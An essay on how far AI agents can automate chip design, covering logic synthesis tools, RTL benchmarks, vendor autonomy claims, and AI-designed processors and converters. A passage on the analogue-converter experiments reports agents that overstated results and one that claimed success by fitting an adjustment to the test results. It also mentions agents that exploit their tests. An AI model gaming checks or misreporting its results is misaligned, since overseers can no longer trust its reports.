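In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. He says AI products learn to handle unusual cases largely by doing real tasks in real organisations. Developers have to wait for those cases to occur, and customers may not tolerate a product that is still learning. Cotra asked what would follow if AI systems could use games, code and simulations, where data is plentiful, to learn how to learn, and then apply that skill elsewhere.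 Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view, as would "truly convincing simulations".

Cotra and Narayanan roughly agree on the test, but it is hard to run. They discuss how few good measures of transfer there are, and Cotra notes that outsiders can't tell whether a task is new to a model because they don't know what it trained on. Hardware companies could do better because they have design rules they have never published. A company could count how many worked examples each generation of models needs before it can apply those rules. If AI research became steadily more automated and that number hardly fell, it would seriously weaken Cotra's argument. Narayanan would also test how the systems perform when errors are expensive, since a system can learn a manufacturing process from ten examples and still ruin too much silicon to be worth using.

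This mechanism sets an initial order of software, then AI research, then physical engineering, but it doesn't imply that chips come before gearboxes, since a system that learns quickly could take up both at once. Cotra doesn't rely on the strict version. She told Lee that her forecast assumes people automate physical and software work in parallel, which she said they are "very much trying now" (Cotra and Lee). Her two answers to his worry about unwritten know-how also draw on different mechanisms, because training AI on the technicians' work needs no breakthrough in learning, whereas having AI work out the know-how for itself does.

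### Better design tools

Agents can also help by improving the programs that hardware designers use. This route assumes little beyond premise 1, because simulators and layout programs are software.

The clearest demonstration used ABC, an open-source logic synthesis program that researchers and companies have relied on for about two decades. Yu and Ren, who work at Nvidia, used agents to improve a version with 1.2 million lines of code. Three agents each edited one part of the program: the order of the optimisation steps, the steps themselves, or the code that matches the logic to the gates a factory offers. A fourth planned the work. After each edit, the system compiled the program, ran it on standard circuits and formally checked that the circuits still computed the same thing. It reverted edits that made the results worse and usually kept those that made the circuits smaller or faster.

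The final version was 8.3% better than the starting point on a combined measure of circuit area and delay. The language models cost about $2,400 in total, not counting the 87 machines. The starting point already included several improvements to ABC by human researchers, which account for more than two-thirds of the total gain over standard ABC. The agents were good at adjusting thresholds and extending existing methods. When they attempted entirely new algorithms, the program tended to crash, fail to compile or give subtly wrong results. Yu and Ren had also written the agents a tutorial on the program, and they conclude that agents do well at this only with enough guidance from people who know the field.

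The formal check made it safe to let agents work on so much code, but it confirmed only that ABC handled the test circuits correctly, which doesn't prove it correct for every circuit. The checker was also one of ABC's own commands, and a separate program would guard better against agents that exploit their tests.

An 8.3% better circuit is useful, but it doesn't replace an engineer and may not shorten a project by even a day. In Cotra's terms, better tools raise Y(H, M), the output of people and machines together, but can leave Y(0, M), the output of machines alone, at zero. Faster checkers could matter more than better circuits. Youngman and colleagues mention models that predict a chip's power use with less than 2% error and more than six times as fast as the usual tools. If a 12-hour check became six times faster, an agent could make 360 attempts a month instead of 60. In *AI+HW 2035*,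 a ten-year roadmap from university and industry researchers, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) also look to differentiable simulators. These calculate how small changes to the design would affect the result, so one run can show how to improve the design as well as whether it passed.

Agents may also be able to speed up formal checkers. Equivalence checkers look for an input on which two circuits disagree, and they do this with SAT solvers, programs that search for an input satisfying a set of logical conditions. In an earlier Nvidia project, SATLUTION, agents rewrote SAT solvers, and the rewritten solvers beat human-built winners of the field's annual competition.

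The tool-building argument would fail if the gains didn't carry over to the finished product. Yu and Ren measured their gains before layout, and Huxiu reports that circuits that look better after synthesis often turn out no better once the tools have placed and wired them. The argument would also fail in any field where designers are limited by something other than their tools. It doesn't imply any order of steps. Someone could improve a program for simulating gears this year and one for chips the next, and neither improvement would have to wait for AI to design anything.

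### When the simulator is wrong

Direct transfer, practice for AI research and better tools all rely heavily on simulation, and a design can do well in simulation and then fail in reality. The risk grows with the number of designs tested. Suppose the simulator's errors vary as much from design to design as real quality does, and both follow a bell curve. On average, half of the top-scoring design's lead over the average design will then be error. Testing more designs raises the top score, but half of the larger lead will still be error.

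Designers can limit the damage by using checkers in layers. An agent might run thousands of two-minute checks, send the best 60 designs to a 12-hour check, and let an engineer choose one to build. This works if the slow check covers physics that the quick one leaves out, and if the quick one hasn't already rejected the good designs. It also takes time. In chip design, the later stages can take days to return a result, according to Huxiu.

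Training environments can also include the slower checks, so that a model doesn't learn to satisfy only the quick ones. A company's own records are even more valuable, because they show how designs behaved once built. Agents could use these records to correct the simulator, which would narrow the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and built behaviour. They can write the corrected simulator in an afternoon, but a new kind of machine has no records until someone has built and tested a few.

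## Writing and verifying chip logic

Premise 3 of the chain is that AI's skill at software extends to writing chip logic, the hardware work most like programming. Agents now write small circuits almost without error, and they have improved the logic of some very advanced chips. They have done much worse at writing whole processors.

### From specification to tape-out

A digital chip begins as a specification, a document that states what the chip must do. Suppose a clock display needs a circuit that counts from 0 to 9 and then starts again. A reset input sets the count to 0, and an enable input pauses the count whenever it is off. An engineer turns this into RTL, which in the Verilog language might read:

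```
module digit (input clk, input rst, input en, output reg [3:0] q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    if (rst)       q <= 0;
    else if (en)
      if (q == 9)  q <= 0;
      else         q <= q + 1;
endmodule
```

The count, q, is stored in four bits. At each tick of the chip's clock, it goes to 0 if reset is on. If reset is off and enable is on, it rises by one, or returns to 0 if it was at 9. If both are off, it keeps its value.

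Engineers next verify that the code meets the specification. A synthesis program then converts the code into four flip-flops, which store one bit each, and a few logic gates that compute the next count. Placement gives every gate a position on the silicon, and routing draws the wires between them. The wires matter because signals take time to travel. In a chip that runs at 1 GHz, a signal has one nanosecond to leave a flip-flop, pass through the gates and reach the next flip-flop, so a circuit with correct logic can still be too slow.

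The final checks, called sign-off, confirm that signals arrive in time, that the layout obeys the factory's rules on widths and spacings, and that the wiring matches the circuit. The company then sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Fixing a mistake in the counter takes a few minutes of editing before tape-out but may require a new manufacturing run afterwards.

### How an agent writes RTL

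Mohammed (2025), in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, built two simple processors using an agent with a typical working loop. The agent first wrote a blueprint listing the processor's modules, their connections and their signal widths. It then wrote the RTL and a test program for each module. A quick check looked for syntax and structural errors, and a simulator ran the tests. When something failed, the agent read the error log and proposed a repair, which Mohammed approved or rejected before the agent tried again. After a set number of attempts, such as three, he could edit the code himself. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, describe this arrangement as two loops, a fast one that removes syntax errors and a slow one that uses simulation or proof to find faults in behaviour.

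The work took only around a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per processor. But the assembled processors failed even though their individual modules had passed their own tests. The instruction memory had no program file to load. Once Mohammed supplied one, it became clear that modules used different widths for the data they exchanged. The decoding and execution modules also used different codes for the same instruction.

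Mohammed used 2025 models, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. But with any model, testing one module can't reveal that a neighbouring module was built on a different assumption. He dealt with this by keeping all the codes and widths in one shared file and testing the whole processor against a Python reference model that predicted the contents of registers and memory after every instruction.

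### Simulation, coverage and proof

A simulator shows what a circuit does on the inputs someone thought to try. Suppose an agent writes the core of the counter like this instead:

```
    if (rst)          q <= 0;
    else if (q == 9)  q <= 0;
    else if (en)      q <= q + 1;
```

The test program resets the counter, lets it run for 20 ticks, pauses it at 3 for a while and starts it again. Every result is correct. But when paused at 9, the counter goes to 0 at the next tick, even though enable is off.

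Engineers use coverage to judge how thorough their tests are. Code coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, and functional coverage is the share of situations on the engineers' list that the tests reach. The test above runs every line of the faulty counter, reaches every count from 0 to 9, and tries enable both on and off. Its coverage is therefore 100% unless the list includes a count of 9 with enable off. High coverage rules out some gaps in testing, but the tests can still miss a fault that occurs only in a combination nobody listed.

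Formal proof checks a design without relying on engineers to choose good test inputs. An engineer states a property, such as "when reset and enable are both off, q does not change", and a program either proves it for every possible case or returns a counterexample. The counter has only 16 values of q and four combinations of reset and enable, so a computer could try all 64 cases. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion a second. A formal tool avoids testing each input by reasoning about the logic itself. It can run out of time or memory on a large design, so engineers usually prove selected properties of selected blocks and simulate the rest.

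A proof also shows only that the design has the stated property, which may be the wrong one. If the customer wanted the counter to stop at 9, a proof that it starts again at 0 confirms the wrong behaviour. Agents make this problem worse when they write both the design and its checks, because one misreading of the specification can affect both. An agent that thinks the counter should always leave 9 at the next tick will write a test that expects that. Having a different model or a person write the checks helps, as long as they don't misread the specification in the same way.

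AI seems to be making proofs much easier to produce. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing a group of agents on evenings and weekends, took a system from application to tape-out in five weeks, with formal verification at each layer. Earlier verified systems had taken expert teams years. Easier proofs would remove much of the labour of verification and leave people to state what the chip should do.

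### Chips that work the first time

Professional teams usually fail to get a chip right at the first attempt. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 engineers. Of these, 320 worked on chips for manufacture and the rest on FPGAs, chips that can be rewired after they are made. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, writes that only 5% of those working on manufactured chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version from the factory was good enough to go into production. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Foster says it was 24% in the edition before 2024's and about 30% historically.

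If all 320 participants answered, the 5% figure has a sampling error of only two or three points either way, so chance doesn't explain the drop since 2024. The mix of respondents might explain part of it, because designers of processors and AI chips were especially well represented. Siemens also changed how it recruited participants in 2024, which makes the longer decline less certain. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits if verification looks difficult.

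The decline came while AI tools were spreading through the industry, but the survey can't show whether they caused it or prevented a worse one. Foster won't name a cause, but he points out that chips now combine many processors with software and security features, and that firmware, power and clocking, as well as faulty logic, contribute to failures. Verification already takes about half of project time, and most projects run late.

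This sets a low bar for premise 3, because an AI system whose chips needed a second attempt would be doing no worse than most human teams. But those teams also tested their designs before tape-out, so passing test results from an agent are weak evidence that its chip will work.

### Benchmarks of RTL generation

The public benchmarks ask a system to write RTL from a description and count how many of its designs pass the benchmark's own tests. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) reports results from April for a system in which several agents write, check and repair the code:

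| Benchmark | Task | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | Small modules, 16 lines on average | 98.7% |
| CVDP | Industrial problems | 94.7% |
| ChipBench, overall | Harder designs | 33.3% |
| ChipBench, hierarchical designs | Modules that contain other modules | 50% |
| ChipBench, processor designs | Processor components | 11.1% |

VerilogEval can now measure little. Zang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved about 63% of it, and they compare relying on such tests to judging an aircraft engineer by paper planes. ChipBench is more informative. As of April, no published system had passed 40% on it, and ChipCraftBrain's agents did worst on complex control logic, the circuits that control when each operation happens. But those agents had only five rounds of repair, and agents that benefit from days of testing and fixing would probably do better with more rounds.

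OpenAI has tested newer models on complete processors. It gave each model the RTL of two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, and asked it to make them run more instructions per second. A design scored zero if it failed the simulation checks or took up more than 16 times the original area. OpenAI ran the other designs on programs hidden from the model and multiplied the instructions completed per clock cycle by an estimate of the highest clock speed. The best result it had observed on each core counted as 1.0. With about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average on both cores, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol on both.

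In a second test by OpenAI, the models designed a core from written requirements, and all five did better at this than at improving the existing one. OpenAI explains this partly by the requirements, which let the models leave out features of the original cores, such as performance counters and some instructions, that did little for speed on the test programs. The area limit was also very generous. The top of the scale is the best design OpenAI observed, so the scale ranks the models but doesn't show how they compare with a good human designer.

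The results on commercial chips are more persuasive. OpenAI's models rewrote parts of AMD's flagship graphics processor and improved power, performance and area by up to 14% over versions that AMD had already optimised heavily. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacture. OpenAI estimates that the work achieved roughly a year of progress in under five months. The models used Synopsys tools to verify that each rewritten block behaved as before.

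An agent that rewrites a working circuit has a complete reference for correct behaviour, much as the agents that ported Bun had the old program, but an agent that designs a new circuit has only the specification. Because the benchmarks supply the checker, they also leave out half of the job, which is writing tests that catch the model's own faults.

### What the toolmakers claim

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three big makers of chip-design software, now sell agents that run their existing tools. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) compares their claims and finds that every speed figure comes from the vendors or their customers. The main ones are these:

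| Product and source of the figure | Claimed gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence ChipStack; measurer not stated, in use at Nvidia | Over 40x, from five weeks to under a day | One loop of RTL validation |
| Cadence ChipStack; Cadence | Up to 10x | Front-end design and verification tasks |
| Cadence ChipStack; Altera, a customer | About 10x "in some areas" | Verification effort |
| Synopsys AgentEngineer; Synopsys | Up to 50x | Time to validated RTL, against its own tools without agents |
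| Synopsys AgentEngineer; Synopsys | 2x, in select cases up to 5x | Specification to verified RTL, against a team's four to six months |
| Synopsys AgentEngineer; Synopsys, with AMD evaluating | 25–40% | Debugging time, in early evaluations |
| Synopsys tools; Fujitsu, a customer | 10–30% | Productivity in generating RTL code |
| Siemens agents; Siemens | More than 10x | Library characterisation |

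Siemens' number is for a narrower job, measuring the speed and power of the standard gates that designers build chips from. The comparable evidence for its RTL and verification agents is a remark by a director at the chip company MediaTek, who called the gains "immediate and significant".

Synopsys's "up to 50x" and Fujitsu's 10–30% both describe speedups from the same vendor's tools, and both could be true because they cover different work. The 50x figure is a best case for reaching validated RTL, where agents can run many simulations at once and act on the results without waiting for an engineer. The 10–30% figure is for writing the code, and at that rate ten weeks of coding would take about eight or nine.

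If validation takes half of a project's time and the other half stays the same, even a real fiftyfold gain in validation would leave the project taking 51% as long as before, or make it about twice as fast. Synopsys claims a similar speedup for the whole path from specification to verified RTL. This is the most useful of its figures because the baseline is a team of people doing the entire job. Buyers will be able to test some of these claims when Synopsys releases Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents, which it plans to make generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

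### "Level 4" and "Level 5"

Vendors also describe their agents by numbered levels of autonomy, which resemble the levels used for self-driving cars. Car makers share one published scale. Chip-tool vendors each write their own, and academics have added others. Cadence's scale and the one proposed by Zang and colleagues differ at almost every step:

| Level | Cadence | Zang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
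| 0 | Not used | People draw the layout by hand |
| 1 | AI optimises | Programs solve sub-problems that people set |
| 2 | A language model converses with the engineer | AI predicts results and advises |
| 3 | AI handles complex reasoning | AI carries out tasks while people monitor |
| 4 | Agents run workflows | AI runs the flow from RTL to layout with no human intervention |
| 5 | AI goes from specification to verification with "minimal human intervention" | Not used |

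In June Cadence announced that its agent had reached Level 5. Rob Knoth, a senior director there, told Tom's Hardware that the demonstration was "bounded Level 5 in one domain" and that most of the technology was at an advanced Level 4. On the academic scale, an agent that does one kind of task under supervision is at Level 3. Cadence's Level 5 also ends at verification, while the academic Level 4 includes the layout work that follows.

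Synopsys uses a third scale, from one agent working on a single step to groups of agents that make decisions autonomously. It claimed Level 4 in March for its path from specification to RTL and now claims Level 5 for agents that work on long tasks, but it also says human engineers "will and must always be in the loop". Siemens doesn't use numbered levels. A buyer learns less from these levels than from asking which steps the agent completes, who approves the result and how often someone has to intervene.

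### Redwood

The boldest claim about AI-written chip logic comes from the start-up Architect Labs, which in August 2026 announced Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and drones (unrelated to Redwood Research). Two human architects wrote the specification. According to the company's paper, *Redwood* (2026), its AI system then produced the RTL, the test environments, the formal proofs and the firmware in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification. The two weeks exclude the architects' work on the specification.

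Redwood runs on an FPGA, and the company demonstrated it live at this year's Design Automation Conference. This is real evidence that the logic works, since a faulty design would be unlikely to run a language model. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement, reports that every block reached at least 95% coverage and that the first RTL to move from simulation to the FPGA showed no bugs. The company can change the specification and have a re-verified version running within 48 hours, except for full-chip runs, where the design tools take longer. This speed may matter more than the first result, because it lets architects see the consequences of a decision while they can still change it.

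The comparison with Nvidia is weaker. Architect Labs claims 1.75 times the speed of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and 3.4 times the performance per watt, but both figures describe a chip that doesn't exist. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that the company measured the FPGA version and used the results to model a chip made with Samsung's 8 nm process. A Russian report, *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), gives the numbers for Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model:

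| | Clock speed | Tokens per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood on the FPGA, measured | 250 MHz | 12.1 | not given |
| Jetson Orin Nano, measured | 1,020 MHz | 28 | 2.59 W |
| Redwood at 8 nm, projected | not given | 49 | 1.335 W |

Multiplying the FPGA's 12.1 tokens per second by the ratio of the two measured clock speeds gives 49.4. The projection therefore seems to assume that Redwood would run at the Jetson's clock speed and that its memory would keep up. Redwood would need about 580 MHz just to match the Jetson.

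Clock speeds often fall during layout. Architect Labs' later processor, Frostbite, reached 800 MHz in early synthesis but only 500 MHz in the final layout, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. If Redwood's clock speed fell by the same proportion from 1,020 MHz, Redwood would be about 10% faster than the Jetson. Nvidia has also announced a faster and more efficient successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027.

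Outside assessments so far rest on Architect Labs' own measurements. In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, the analyst Peddie writes that the project "remains a prototype and a projection", though he considers it a useful look at how hardware and software might be designed together. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* also stresses that Redwood has not been taped out. Architect Labs is working towards having TSMC make it.

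For Frostbite, the company had its agents write more of the specification. People chose the programs the processor should run well, and the agents chose the architecture. Their first plan, a 141-page document in English, contained many physically impossible figures, and the team later deleted it. The agents then wrote the specification in the company's own formal language, which translates into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports more than 800,000 lines of Lean for 31 hardware blocks. The formal specification exposes contradictions that would go unnoticed in English. But the simulation model and the RTL both derive from it, so a wrong decision in the specification can reach both and still pass every comparison between them.

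## Chip layout, analogue circuits and complete chips

Premise 4 of the chain is that AI's skill extends from a chip's logic to its layout, and so to whole chips that a factory can make. Agents can now take a very small processor from a written specification to a finished layout within a day. On larger designs, they still leave errors that would lead a factory to reject the design. People designed the architecture of OpenAI's Jalapeño, the most impressive chip made with AI's help, and OpenAI relied on Broadcom to turn the design into silicon.

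### Why layout is harder than logic

Chip logic either meets its specification or doesn't. A layout also has rules to obey, but many layouts obey them, and they differ in speed, power and area. Improving one of these usually makes another worse.

A single long wire shows how this happens. A signal's travel time along a plain wire grows with the square of the wire's length, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance to charge. Suppose a signal takes 400 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to cross a wire, which is 40% of a clock cycle at 1 GHz. An engineer can put a buffer, a small amplifier, halfway along it. The signal then crosses each half in 100 picoseconds, and if the buffer adds 20, the total falls to 220. With three evenly spaced buffers it falls to 160, but with seven it rises again to 190. Every buffer also uses power and takes up room, so nearby gates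 have to move and some of their wires get longer. None of this appears in the RTL, because it doesn't specify where the circuits are.

*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes layout as a series of stages. Engineers first make a floorplan, which positions the chip's large blocks, and add a grid of power wires. They then place the small gates, build the network that distributes the clock signal and route the remaining wires. Finally, they repair whatever is still too slow or breaks a rule. An early mistake often shows up only much later. For example, if two memories are too close together, the wires between them may not fit, and the agent has to work out that the fault lies in the floorplan, not the routing.

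How long an agent waits for feedback depends mostly on the size of the design. In *NL2GDS*, Eland, Thiyagalingam and colleagues (2026) ran a small multiplier through an open-source layout program in 132 seconds. At that speed, an agent could try about 19,600 layouts in a 30-day month, compared with 15 for a commercial chip that takes two days per run.

### Concepts and tools

PDAgent-Bench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, consists of 353 tasks. Some test what a model knows about layout, while others ask it to write scripts, the lists of commands that operate the commercial layout programs. They tested 11 models, of which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the strongest. These are the best scores on the first attempt:

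| Task | Number of tasks | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of layout | 90 | 82.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Scripts for formal verification | 22 | 81.8% | GPT-5.5 |
| Finding the cause of a problem | 21 | 76.2% | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Reading the tools' reports | 11 | 74.6% | GPT-5.5 |
| Scripts for late repairs | 10 | 50% | GPT-5.5 and two others |
| Layout scripts for a Synopsys program | 88 | 45.5% | GPT-5.5 |
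| Layout scripts for a Cadence program | 90 | 42.2% | GPT-5.5 |

(Sonnet 4.6 was also the grader of the written answers. When three engineers regraded the knowledge questions, GPT-5.1 came out slightly ahead.)

The models have much more knowledge of layout than they can apply through the layout programs, but most of their mistakes in scripts are small. Of GPT-5.5's 52 failures with the Cadence program, only four involved the wrong command. In the others, it mostly chose the right commands but got their options wrong or left out a step. For example, it wrote `-report_dir` instead of `-outDir`. An engineer could quickly fix that with the manual, and an agent might be able to fix it by running the script and reading the error message. The script tests didn't allow this, so they probably understate what the models could do if they could run and correct their scripts.

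Li and colleagues also conclude that models are much better at reading reports than at diagnosing problems. Their scores for the best model, GPT-5.5, don't support this, since it got 75% on one and 73% on the other. Both sets of questions are also small.

The remaining ten tasks required an agent to take a design all the way through layout. Li and colleagues gave it a library of "skills" based on senior engineers' experience, with example scripts, advice on settings and instructions for diagnosing faults. Without the library, the agent failed in the first stages. When it could search the manuals instead, it got past the second stage on only a few designs. But these tests used GPT-5 mini, which wrote correct layout scripts only 6% of the time for one program and 13% for the other. They therefore show little about how well a stronger model would do with the manuals alone.

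With the library, the same small model finished all ten layouts, using the tools an average of 53 times per design. Six layouts met their timing targets and broke no design rules, including one for a RISC-V processor with 15,000 cells. (Cells are the ready-made gates from which designers build a chip, and RISC-V is an open standard for a processor's instructions.) A larger processor, with 755,000 cells, ended with 125 rule violations, and an AI accelerator with 1.48 million cells ended with 85. A tiny serial-port controller broke no rules but missed its timing target by 0.09 nanoseconds. The test did not check whether each layout's wiring matched the intended circuit, so even the six clean layouts had not passed every sign-off check.

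The library is relevant to Lee's worry about tacit knowledge because it suggests that experienced engineers can write down enough of what they know for a weak model to lay out a modest chip. They have to do this separately for each factory process and each layout program, but agents can then reuse the result any number of times.

Eland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with OpenLane, a free layout program with about 800 settings. Language models had trouble even writing the file that starts it. They did much better when the team's system retrieved relevant documentation and examples of successful designs for them. The complete system asks a user what a circuit should do, writes the RTL and produces the layout. Its circuits beat standard benchmark designs from 1985 and 1989 on 13 of 15 measurements of area, delay and power. These circuits are very small, so the results are weak evidence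 of how the system would perform on a modern processor.

### AlphaChip

The best-known attempt to automate part of layout predates these agents. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the system now called AlphaChip, which places a chip's macros, the large ready-made blocks such as memories, one at a time on a grid. It learns by reinforcement learning, making many attempts and adjusting itself towards those that score well. The score was a quick estimate based on wire length and crowding, because running a full layout after every attempt would have taken far too long. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues claimed that the system took under six hours to produce floorplans as good as or better than those of human experts in power, performance and area.

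Critics doubted that reinforcement learning explained Google's results. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the parts of the method that Google hadn't released. They found that a commercial program and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often did better. Igor Markov argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google had withheld too much data for anyone to verify its claims. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's team hadn't first trained the method on earlier chip blocks, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too early.

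Google also points to its own use of the system. In 2024 Google DeepMind said it had used AlphaChip on three generations of its AI chips, though it has published little detail since, according to Tom's Hardware. This use shows that the placements were good enough to manufacture, but not whether an older method would have done as well, which was the critics' main point.

Language models have since begun to do the same job. Li and colleagues showed a picture of the layout to a small vision-language model and let it revise its macro placement up to five times. On one processor design, the total timing shortfall was about one-sixtieth of that from the best specialised placement program they compared, although the layout took up more area. They did not include Google's system in the comparison.

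### A processor from 219 words

The start-up Verkor has given the most complete demonstration of premise 4. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that Verkor's agent produced a RISC-V processor, VerCore, from a 219-word list of requirements in 12 hours without help. The agent wrote the RTL and the tests, fixed the faults it found and adjusted the design until the layout met its timing target. It made several versions, each with a layout about 70 micrometres square.

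VerCore is a simple processor that executes instructions in order and starts at most one per clock cycle. In simulation it runs at 1.48 GHz and scores 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare this with an Intel Celeron from 2011.

No factory could make the agent's layout as it stands, although it has been described as ready for tape-out. Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, explains that the agent used ASAP7, a free academic kit that models a typical 7-nanometre process. A manufacturer's real process has its own rules and cells, so an agent would have to redo the layout for it, and the clock speed might change.

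Verkor has since built the processor's logic on an FPGA. In July, Embedder and Verkor (2026) announced that this version was "fully operational" and that Embedder's agent was writing software for it. The FPGA tests whether VerCore executes instructions correctly, but it can't test the layout or the 1.48 GHz clock speed, because an FPGA has its own fixed wiring and usually runs much more slowly. There is no public sign that anyone has manufactured VerCore or that an outside group has tested it.

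The task also suited the agent. Spike, a free RISC-V simulator, gave it an exact model of correct behaviour. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the language models' training data may have included open RISC-V processors. It adds that the first version of the agent was weak at choosing an architecture, understood timing poorly and needed a very precise specification. Verkor's improved agent took 80 hours to design an accelerator for TurboQuant, a way of compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while it runs. This is better evidence of general skill, because far fewer public examples of such accelerators exist.

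Testing on FPGAs during design has revealed faults that short simulations would miss. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents gradually developed a basic processor into one that can start three instructions at once and execute them out of order. It scores 5.61 CoreMark points per megahertz, compared with 2.2 for VerCore, though it runs at only 130 MHz. One change to the predictor, the part that guesses which instructions will come next, seemed to work at first, but after 237 rounds of the benchmark the processor became slower and stayed slower. The agents were able to trace the problem to the RTL because they had let the test run long enough.

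### Analogue circuits

Digital circuits tolerate small disturbances because each voltage only has to be read as high or low. Analogue circuits handle signals that vary continuously, such as the voltage from a microphone, so even a slight disturbance changes the result. Most complete chips need some analogue parts, for example to regulate power or to communicate with the outside world.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing transistor sizes, because a small change in one can affect several measures of performance at once. Yu, Torbunov and colleagues (2026) argue in *AUTOSIZER* that language models are poorly suited to such precise numerical work. In their system, the model therefore analyses the circuit and identifies which sizes matter most, while ordinary optimisation programs search for the best values. One amplifier had four transistor widths with nine possible values each, or 6,561 combinations.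 The model fixed one width and narrowed the range of the others, which left 80 combinations to search. If the search finds no good design, the model widens the ranges and the programs search again.

Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, gave general coding agents a much larger share of the work. The October paper reports how agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. The converter compares the voltage with half of the full range, then with a quarter or three quarters depending on the result, and so on, making one comparison for each of its 11 bits. The comparison voltages come from a bank of capacitors whose sizes must have exact ratios.

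The agents wrote programs that drew the circuit and its layout, ran free design tools, read the results and revised the programs, often hundreds of times. They used an openly available 130-nanometre process. The main target was a signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio (SNDR) of at least 60 decibels in a simulation of the finished layout. The standard formula for a converter's effective number of bits is

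(SNDR − 1.76) / 6.02,

so the target corresponds to about 9.7 accurate bits. Yoshioka tried three approaches:

| | With an existing design as a reference | Specification only | Specification plus a prescribed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNDR before layout | 66.0 dB | 61.2 dB | 66.8 dB |
| SNDR after first layout | 57.7 dB | 52.2 dB | 53.9 dB |
| Final SNDR | 63.7 dB | 59.9 dB | 62.0 dB |
| Area in square micrometres | 35,723 | 99,745 | 55,498 |
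| Time to sign-off | 18.9 hours | not reached | 26.8 hours |
| Extra help | none | human advice, stronger model | stronger model |

All three circuits met the target before layout but fell well short of it afterwards. The reference came from Yoshioka's earlier 65-nanometre converter, with the manufacturer's confidential details removed. It helped mainly in the layout, where the agent did not have to invent a floorplan.

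How that agent recovered the lost performance is one of the paper's strongest signs of engineering skill. It removed one kind of stray electrical effect at a time from the simulation and found that the wiring was adding unequal amounts of capacitance to the capacitors. It then wrote a small model of the converter, rearranged the capacitors in concentric rings and predicted an SNDR of 63.9 dB, compared with 63.6 dB in the full simulation.

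This agent reached sign-off "without human intervention", but Yoshioka had done a lot in advance. Besides its specification and reference, it received area targets for each block and advice on arranging the capacitors, as did all the other agents. At three checkpoints, a supervising agent sent every agent a standard request that Yoshioka had written, first to inspect a picture of the layout, then to explain any loss of performance by changing one thing at a time, and finally to look for faults that the usual checks would miss. The agent with only a specification also needed four pieces of human advice, mostly about a switch that distorted the signal.

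The supervising agent also repeated the measurements. Because of how its tool handled stray capacitance, one agent had reported 66.99 dB for a layout that actually achieved 57.67 dB. Another circuit passed the wiring check even though it lacked connections. Shortly before the deadline, a helper agent claimed success after adjusting how the converter's output was decoded. It had chosen the adjustment after seeing the test results, and a real chip couldn't use it without calibration, so the supervisor rejected it. A company that relied on the agents' own reports would have accepted at least one converter that didn't work as claimed.

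No one has manufactured any of these converters. The simulations leave out electrical noise and the random differences between supposedly identical components, both of which matter a great deal in a converter. Yoshioka finds that the agents' designs use less energy per conversion step than published human designs on the same process, but these omissions bias the comparison in the agents' favour.

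Manufacturers supply the files for their commercial processes under confidentiality agreements, which usually rule out sending them to a cloud model. In a second experiment, Yoshioka therefore tested two open models on university servers, using a confidential 65-nanometre process. Kimi K3 completed five of six analogue design tasks and MiniMax M3 completed two. Neither could diagnose a faulty voltage regulator. A company that isn't allowed to use the best models on its real process may get much less from agents than the public experiments suggest.

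### Jalapeño

Jalapeño is a chip for inference, which means running trained AI models for users. OpenAI developed it from scratch with Broadcom. It is stronger evidence than any simulated design because a factory has made it, and engineering samples have run several language models in the laboratory.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI explored alternative implementations, shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and optimised the arithmetic circuits. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by the design team, the engineers used an internal OpenAI model together with the hardware language XLS and were still making major changes on the day they froze the RTL.

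Tom's Hardware lists the gains that OpenAI reported over human baselines:

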